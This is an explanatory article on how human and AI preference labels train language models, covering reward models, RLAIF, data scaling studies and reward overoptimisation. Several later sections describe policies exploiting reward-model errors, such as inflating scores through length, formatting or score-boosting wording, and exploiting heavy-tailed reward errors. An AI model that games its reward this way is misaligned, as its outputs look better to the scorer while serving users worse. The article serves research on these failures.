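# Human and AI preference labels: how quantity, quality and cost affect training from feedback

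## What are preference labels, and how do they train a language model?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to change how a model answers. When people supply the labels, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. When another language model supplies them, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AI labels are far cheaper than human labels and contain different mistakes, so a developer has to decide how many labels to buy and from which source.

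A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, which produces the supervised baseline, and after that they train it on preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, treats RLHF as one stage among several. Current models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics. Preferences cover qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and how much to say. Comparisons suit this purpose because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

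### One pair, from prompt to reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer a person judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a collection of human judgements on answers from many models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the person marked that answer as better. For training, developers more often sample both answers from the supervised baseline, rather than from different models, so that the labels apply to the kind of text the model being trained writes.

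A preference label holds very little information. Many annotators compare two answers on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually keep only the winner. Lambert notes that both answers can be wrong, and that a model can still learn from a careful label on which is less wrong.

A label on one pair cannot score a new answer. Developers therefore train a reward model, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number. They usually build it from a language model, replacing the final layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with labels they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

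P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability moves towards one as A's lead grows. Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

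loss = −log sigmoid(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)).

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person picks Ramaphosa is sigmoid(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the predicted probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Larger errors lead to larger corrections because the size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gives to the answer the person did not pick. That probability is 0.31 in the example, 0.69 with the scores swapped, and 0.12 when the gap is 2. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore barely changes the model, which is one of several reasons for the diminishing returns discussed in later sections.

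### Training the policy

The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. It starts as a copy of the supervised baseline and writes answers to prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model.

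Maximising the score alone works badly. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers and becomes unreliable on text unlike them, so a policy can drift towards odd text that scores well and reads poorly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

adjusted reward = r(answer) − β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer).

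The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write the Ramaphosa answer, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, and the reward falls from 1.2 to 0.97.

This procedure uses preference labels only to train the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), lists about 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 prompts on which people ranked the model's answers, and 31,000 prompts for training the policy, which had no human labels. The reward model scored all the answers in that last stage, so the policy had no other way to learn anything the labels had missed.

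*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the same pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces r in the loss above with β × log(policy's probability / starting model's probability), so lowering the loss directly raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's.

### Where AI labels enter

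RLAIF replaces the person who compares the two answers with an AI labeller, a language model prompted to make the same comparison. The prompts, the sampled answers, the reward model and the penalised policy training can all stay the same.

The idea comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels on harm. They showed a language model a conversation and two candidate answers, and asked it to choose between them using a written principle. They drew the principle at random from a list of 16, the "constitution" of the title. One principle is to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The process produced 182,831 labelled pairs on harmlessness. The researchers combined these with 135,296 pairs on which people had marked the more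 helpful answer, and trained one reward model on both sets.

So the first RLAIF system used both human and AI labels. People labelled helpfulness and wrote the principles, the worked examples in the labeller's prompt, and 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model generated the other 140,335. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this design did not directly compare human and AI labels, and ran that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

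For summaries of Reddit posts, their labeller's prompt opens with instructions on what makes a summary good, sometimes adds a solved example, then gives the post and two numbered summaries. It ends with "Preferred Summary=", so the natural next token is "1" or "2". The researchers take the probability of each and rescale the two to add up to one. If the labeller gives "1" a log-probability of −0.9 and "2" a log-probability of −1.3, the raw probabilities are about 0.41 and 0.27, and other tokens account for the rest. Rescaling gives the soft label [0.6, 0.4].

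The order of the answers affects which one an AI labeller prefers. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model chose the summary in the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%. They therefore ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Training on soft labels keeps the reward model's scores close when the labeller is unsure which answer is better. The loss becomes a weighted sum. For the label [0.6, 0.4], it is 0.6 times the loss if the first answer wins plus 0.4 times the loss if the second wins. This sum is lowest when the first answer scores 0.405 more than the second, where the sigmoid equals 0.6. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows. In the worked example the gap was 0.8, so a hard label would widen it and this soft label would shrink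 it. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, which they suspected was because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that they roughly matched how often it was right.

This advantage weakens when the labeller reasons in writing before it answers, which Lambert says is now the more common practice. The written reasoning usually names a winner, and the probabilities that follow are close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than leaving them alone. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the same effect in models that score answers, and finds that dropping the reasoning often improves the judgements. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) attributes the effect to the written reasoning already containing a verdict, which the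 verdict token only copies. A probability of 0.99 from such a labeller is therefore weak evidence that the pair was easy to judge. Sampling several lines of reasoning per pair could recover some of the spread, but would take several times the computation.

### What "more data" can mean

"More preference data" can mean at least three things: more prompts, more answers to each prompt, or more labels for each pair of answers. This makes claims about its effect hard to compare.

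The size of a preference dataset can vary widely depending on whether one counts prompts, pairs or labels. MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has 5,323 distinct prompts, 10,461 pairs and about 42,000 labels. Each pair has four labels, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. To imitate ordinary RLHF data, *ResponseRank* keeps one randomly chosen label per pair.

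The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers ranked per prompt. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. Across 33,000 prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. The pairs overlap heavily, since each answer appears in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one training step solved the problem. Overlapping pairs carry less information than the same number of pairs from separate prompts.

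Extra labels on the same pair make the verdict steadier but add no new text. A steadier verdict is useful because labellers often disagree. In InstructGPT, they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

Policy training has a related trade-off, although it involves no labels. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) studies how to split a fixed sampling budget between new prompts and further answers to old ones. If every answer costs the same, its error bound strongly favours new prompts. But reading a new prompt also has a cost, and the best number of answers per prompt grows with the ratio of that cost to the cost of writing an answer, raised to the power of 2/3. An eightfold rise in this ratio would justify four times as many answers per prompt. The paper describes the bound as conservative because it does not separate variation between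 prompts from variation between answers, so this is a rough guide at best.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers measure the effect of labels at different points in the pipeline. Pairwise accuracy tests the reward model alone: it is the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that a person marked as better. Guessing yields 50%. The measure is cheap, because it needs no policy training. (Labeller agreement is the matching figure for an AI labeller: the share of pairs on which it picks the same winner as a person, with [0.6, 0.4] counting as a plain vote for the first answer.)

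A best-of-N score measures the quality of the answers a reward model selects. The supervised baseline generates N answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the one it scores highest, and researchers grade the selected answers. No weights change, so the score depends only on the candidate answers and how well the reward model chooses among them.

Win rate compares two finished policies. Judges see both policies' answers to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the first policy's answer. A win rate of 50% means the two policies are tied. Of the three measures, win rate is the closest to what developers care about and the most expensive to obtain.

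A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels that differed only in the labeller's prompt. The one with a pairwise accuracy of 77.9% produced the worse policy. People preferred summaries from the other policy, whose reward model had an accuracy of 74.2%, in 59% of comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports results for nine strong reward models closely related to the policy. Their accuracy on the benchmark ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the top score came from the reward model with the second-lowest accuracy. Best-of-N scores ranged more widely, from 48.0 to 53.8, and the least accurate reward model had the lowest. Extra labels may therefore make a reward model more accurate without improving the policy.

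Differences in length can distort win rates. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, people preferred the RLHF policy's summaries to the supervised baseline's 73% of the time, but the RLHF summaries were also longer, averaging 161 characters against 132. After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rate fell to 61%.

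## How much do more preference pairs help?

In early measurements, each doubling of the number of preference pairs raised a reward model's pairwise accuracy by about one percentage point, so each gain of that size needed twice as many new labels as the one before. There is less evidence for policies, and it is easy to misread because the main studies that found a plateau gave the policy more training prompts without adding labels. A 2026 study that did add labels found that win rates were still rising at 200,000 labels.

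### Early curves for reward models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. These are probably percentage points. If so, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by a little over three points, and the slightly more than six doublings from the smallest model to the largest raised it by about eleven.

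The task left limited room for improvement, because the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human labeller. On news articles, which were not in its training data, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9%.

Two years later, a group at Anthropic expressed the relationship as a formula. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model and pick the more helpful of two answers at each turn. They then trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in a single pass through the pairs. A model's accuracy partway through that pass is roughly what a smaller dataset would have given, so one run traces a whole curve. For the helpfulness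 pairs they found

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of pairs.

Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm in their formula, and the choice changes the result by a factor of 2.3. Elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2, which is correct only for the natural logarithm. If the formula uses the natural logarithm too, ten times the data adds 0.015 × 2.303, or about 3.5 percentage points, and doubling the data adds about 1.0. With base-ten logarithms, the figures would be 1.5 and 0.45. The natural-logarithm figure for doubling is also close to the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues measured.

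For a reward model with 100 billion parameters, the formula gives an accuracy of 68.5% with 8,000 pairs, 72% with 80,000 and 75.5% with 800,000. Each tenfold increase adds 3.5 percentage points, but the second requires 720,000 more pairs, compared with 72,000 for the first. The figure for 800,000 pairs is an extrapolation, since the main dataset held only about 96,000 helpfulness pairs.

The two papers disagree about whether a larger model or more data helps more. In the Anthropic formula, doubling the parameters adds only about 0.5 points, half as much as doubling the data. Stiennon and colleagues gained more from a larger model. The tasks were different, and the Anthropic reward models had trained on comparisons drawn from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training on the crowdworkers' labels. Neither ratio seems safe to apply to a new dataset.

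The formula also failed outside the helpfulness data. When Bai and colleagues mixed in pairs on harmlessness, the curves became less regular, probably because conversations meant to provoke harmful answers differ so much from ordinary requests. When they trained on the summary comparisons from 2020, the curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula described them. They tentatively link this to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

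Accuracy also fell when both answers in a pair were good. Good answers differ in subtler ways, their scores are closer together, and the training data contained few of them. As a policy improves, it produces more good answers, so an extra point of accuracy on ordinary pairs may help a strong policy less than a weak one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They found that the best quality reached by selecting answers with the reward model grew as the square root of the logarithm of that number, a little more slowly than the logarithm itself.

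### Fifteen million pairs from a forum

Paying people for millions of labels is rarely practical, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used forum votes instead. The researchers, at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and labelled the answer with more net votes as the better one, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass over these pairs and measured the loss on twelve test sets during training.

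Three of the sets test whether a reward model detects answers with planted flaws, such as a good answer with a factual error inserted or a well-written answer that is off topic. On these sets, the loss fell as a power law for every model size, so each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same proportion.

Six sets have right answers, in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, and following instructions. On these the benefit depended on the size of the model:

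- The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six.
- The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on a basic coding test and on following instructions, but its loss rose on harder sets, including graduate-level science questions.
- The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

So for a small reward model, more pairs of this kind can be useless or even harmful on hard questions.

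The last three sets are subjective. Their labels come from users of Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare answers from anonymous models), trained annotators for the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4. The loss on these sets soon stopped falling, or rose, at every model size. This is awkward for developers, who buy preference labels largely for qualities that have no right answer.

Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to style. Early in training, their reward models relied heavily on length. On held-out forum pairs in which the better answer was longer, accuracy reached 82% almost immediately and stayed near that level. When the better answer was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data therefore made the models less dependent on length, but many of the people and AI models that produced the subjective labels still favoured long,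 heavily formatted answers. A reward model that stops rewarding length loses points on such a test even if its judgement of content improves.

To check this, Wang and colleagues predicted each test label from the reward model's scores together with the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. With style accounted for, the largest model did better than the middle one, except on GPT-4's labels. Extra training data still brought no improvement, and they do not settle on a reason. The adjustment also made little difference on HelpSteer2, where the curve was just as flat. Style therefore seems to explain some of why larger models did not help more, but little of why more data did not help.

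A difference between the people who supplied the training labels and those who supplied the test labels may account for more of it, and is a simpler explanation. In the two earlier studies, the training labels and the main test labels came from the same pool of labellers. The forum study trained on StackExchange users' votes and tested on other people's preferences. A model can learn one population's preferences very precisely from fifteen million votes without learning another's. This would also explain why results on the tests of planted flaws kept improving, since almost everyone agrees that an off-topic answer is worse.

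The point at which extra data stopped helping also depended on the judge. Wang and colleagues had their reward models choose the best of 256 answers, then scored the chosen answers on two benchmarks that use an AI judge. With the largest reward model, results on Alpaca Eval, whose judge tends to favour long answers, peaked after 0.6 million pairs. Results on Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, improved until about 10 million pairs, roughly seventeen times as many.

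Smooth curves may also miss late changes. The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but one drop in one run is weak evidence for that.

### The source of the pairs

Before choosing StackExchange, the same researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table shows the scores in per cent. The first row uses Chatbot Arena labels, the second averages five tests with right answers, and the other three are general benchmarks for reward models.

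| Test | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 |
| Right answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 |

StackExchange pairs did best on every test. On RMB they beat Reddit pairs by 17 points. If Reddit improved at the Anthropic rate of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in pairs, it would need about 100,000 times as many to catch up. That figure is only rough because the tests are different, but it suggests that a developer with poor pairs should look for a better source before collecting more. StackExchange's advantage does not seem to come from its broad subject matter, because pairs from its mathematics board alone did about as well.

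Three public preference datasets show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker because they differ in content as well as size. Wang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (800,000). Accuracy on Chatbot Arena labels was 63.3%, 63.2% and 66.2%, so the second dataset did no better than the first despite being fourteen times the size. The largest dataset helped more on mathematics, where the scores were 71.0%, 71.8% and 79.0%. On a test of harmlessness, scores fell as the datasets grew, from 72.7% to 69.7% to 62.9%.

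Forum votes can also replace some of the paid labels. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 69.9% on mathematics after training on HelpSteer2 alone, and 77.2% when it trained on the forum pairs first. Training on 800,000 RLHFlow pairs without the forum data gave 79.4%. Filtering can also help a lot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the paper's mostly curated set of 40 million pairs beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average.

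### More prompts for the policy

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI measured both halves of the process. They trained more than 20 models, mostly on mathematics, coding and general chat.

One experiment compared the effect on a reward model of adding new prompts with that of adding more answers to old ones. One series of runs used all 11,000 mathematics questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from 1,375, an eighth of the set. Both series therefore started at 55,000 examples. At equal size, the reward model trained on more questions picked better answers, and its advantage was larger when it chose among 64 answers than among 4. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so the result may not carry over exactly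 to preference pairs.

Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts to train the policy and tracked its test scores during training. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on mathematics and coding rose quickly at first and then barely moved. Gains from sampling more answers to each prompt also levelled off, with most of the improvement coming between one answer and four. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks was 50.7 before this training, 53.5 with four answers per prompt and 53.6 with sixteen.

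Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. The average gain on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which suggests that an undersized reward model wasn't the main cause. Part of the decline may be because stronger models start with higher scores and have less room to improve.

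These results are weaker evidence about labels than they may appear, because policy training uses no new labels. The plateau over 200,000 prompts shows how much a policy can learn from a fixed reward model. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model cause the plateau, which is consistent with reward rising steadily while test scores did not improve.

An earlier experiment supports this. Bai and colleagues split their labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first reward model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher. By then the policies were partly exploiting mistakes specific to the first model's half of the labels. More labels, but not more prompts, would probably have delayed this divergence.

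### When extra prompts made results worse

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance ran a much larger version of the prompt experiment in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They added five million newly collected prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined.

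To find out why, they looked at how their reward model scored answers to the new prompts. This reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two are equally good. The reference is the known solution if the task has one, and otherwise the best of several answers from the supervised baseline. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, which suggested that they were better than the references. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns of wording that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

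Their remedy, which they call Pre-PPO, selects prompts before training begins:

1. Use the reward model to score a model's answers to the new prompts.
2. Adjust the scores within each subject, so that creative writing and mathematics are comparable.
3. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, and add them to the original million.

A low score suggests that the policy can still learn from a prompt and is not yet exploiting flaws in the reward model. In the smaller model, with about 25 billion parameters, the selected prompts made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, training on the original prompts levelled off, while training on the selected ones kept improving until step 4,000. In the larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, selection raised the overall score on a hard test set from 34.0 to 35.1. Training on mathematics and coding before other tasks brought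 it to 35.4.

Overall performance fell noticeably when Shen and colleagues kept more of the new prompts, raising the share from 10% (about half a million prompts) to 20% (one million) and then 50% (2.5 million). They conclude that good prompts are scarce. Put another way, a larger share adds back the prompts on which the reward model is easiest to exploit. They ran this comparison only on the smaller model.

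The strongest evidence that the reward limits improvement comes from comparing tasks within this study. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks where a program could check the answer, for example by running code. They improved until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model could compare answers with a known solution. On tasks where the reward model had only the supervised baseline's best answer for comparison, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. This last group includes creative writing and similar tasks, for which developers depend most on preference labels. Shen and colleagues also blame a steady loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves less to choose between.

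### More labels for the policy

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) varied the number of labels directly in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used up to 200,000 prompts, with one labelled pair for each. They measured the win rate against the supervised baseline on 1,000 separate prompts.

Their standard method, offline RLHF, collects all the pairs from the starting model before training begins. Its win rate was still improving at 200,000 labels. The researchers present this partly as an answer to Hou and colleagues, and argue that plotting results against the number of labels, rather than its logarithm, hides differences between methods. The two findings are compatible because Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and added prompts, while these researchers improved the reward model as they added labels.

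The larger result is about which pairs to label. In the team's best method, the policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the labeller gets the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, the reward model has 100 small add-on networks that each make a prediction, and the method picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it would choose "positive" and "Neutral." over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The reward model and the policy both update after every batch of 64 labels, so new pairs always come from the current policy.

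One online training method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model as labels arrived, and the rest came from choosing informative pairs to label. Earlier versions of online training collapsed after a while, but adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented this.

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would do the work of one billion under offline RLHF, a gain of a thousand times. That figure deserves much less weight than the tenfold one. It comes from fitting the curve

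win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The curve assumes that every tenfold increase in labels closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to a 100% win rate, with no ceiling. For offline RLHF, the projection runs to 5,000 times the largest number of labels that the team tried.

The tenfold gain comes from an experiment with simulated labels. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback chose between the answers, and the same model determined the final win rates. Its choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and its preferences did not change between training and testing. People are less consistent, so the gain with human labels could be smaller.

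Some evidence from human labels suggests that fresh pairs help. In 2022, Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 new helpfulness comparisons on answers from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the older pairs. The researchers caution that their crowdworkers had probably also become better at the task during the project.

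## Why do returns diminish even when the labels are right?

Gains shrink even when the labels are correct, for two reasons. First, a reward model trained on a limited number of pairs misjudges some new answers, and optimizing a policy more strongly for the reward model's score produces more of those misjudged answers. Second, even a policy that used its labels perfectly would improve slowly, because the best of many answers is only a little better than the best of a few.

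### Gold reward rises and then falls

Overoptimisation means training so hard against a learned score that the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. Measuring this with people is expensive, because they have to judge new answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better, so every label was right by definition. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. A smaller model's score is the proxy reward.

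One of their prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked the best of N answers. With N at 10 it picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With N at 100 it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy reward had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward had fallen to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves are

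best-of-N: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes use up the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). With a at 1 and b at 0.2, for example, the peak is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, and the whole gain has gone by 25. Halving b would double the peak.

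Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward and reports that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

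### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Picking answers with high proxy rewards then partly picks lucky noise. If both quantities follow normal distributions, the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

When the noise variance is a quarter of the gold variance, 80% of the gain is real. If doubling the labels halved the noise variance, the real share would rise to 89%, and another doubling would raise it to 94%. So this kind of error produces diminishing returns by itself.

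But it cannot make the gold reward fall. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved more generally that if the error is independent of the true reward, and extreme values of both are rare enough, relaxing the KL penalty lets the true reward keep growing. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training pair, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers so long that this is no longer true.

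Such errors do much more damage when the KL penalty is weak. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. An answer that the proxy scores one point too high therefore gets exp(1/β) times too much weight, which is 2.7 times with β at 1 and 148 times with β at 0.2. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting loss of gold reward exactly in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They also explain why averaging several reward models helps, a remedy that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested. Averaging shrinks the errors that differ between the models but not the errors they share, and reward models built from the same language model often share many.

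The KL penalty may help less than developers hope. Gao and colleagues found that it did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, as early stopping would, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues show that a KL limit can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare. A policy could then greatly raise its average score by occasionally writing a wildly overrated answer, while barely changing its KL divergence. The two open reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, so this failure seems to be more a risk for future reward models than a problem with current ones.

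### What more comparisons changed

Gao and colleagues also found that more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and the loss after 2,000 comparisons was 0.686. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes through the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655.

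The 2,000 figure probably does not apply elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to get started, but they note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this part of the finding. In the newer experiments by Aouad and colleagues, described below, a single smooth curve fits the results from 600 pairs upwards.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Their curves therefore show how far to optimise against a given reward model, but not how much further a developer could optimise after buying more labels.

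### A limit set by the number of pairs

Aouad and colleagues address that question with a deliberately simple model. Imagine a large collection of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution. A prompt makes some of the answers relevant. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without knowing any rewards, so it earns the average reward. A second policy sees labels on some pairs before it picks. Its gain over the starting policy satisfies

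gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where

- σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers;
- K is the KL divergence that the policy may use;
- M is the number of labelled pairs;
- p is the probability that any given answer is relevant to the prompt, which stands for how well labels carry over from one prompt to another;
- min means the smaller of the two quantities, and log is the natural logarithm.

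The proof treats K and M separately. Take K first, and suppose that labels are unlimited. A standard inequality from information theory states that, for any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. The rest takes three steps:

1. Let f be t times an answer's reward above the mean, where t is any positive number. The average of f under the new policy is then t × gain.
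2. The starting policy picks without knowing the rewards, so the rewards it earns are normally distributed, and the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
3. This is true for every t, so use the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and the gain is at most σ√(2K).

Now suppose that the policy can move as far as it likes, and only the labels limit it:

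1. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. Since rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about any other answer, and picking one of those gains nothing on average.
2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Suppose, generously, that the labels revealed their exact rewards. The policy could still do no better than pick the best of them, or pick an unlabelled answer if they were all below average.
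3. To limit the best of these rewards, replace the exponential of the largest by the sum of the exponentials of all of them, which can only be bigger. This gives gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, where the 1 stands for the option of picking an unlabelled answer.
4. This expression has the same form as the one for K, so the same choice of t gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The growth is slow because excellent answers are rare. In a normal distribution, about one answer in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above the mean, and about one in 3.5 million is more than five. The table gives the limit from the labels alone, in units of σ.

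| Labelled pairs | Limit if p = 1 | Limit if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 2.26 |
| 6,000 | 4.33 | 3.10 |
| 60,000 | 4.84 | 3.77 |
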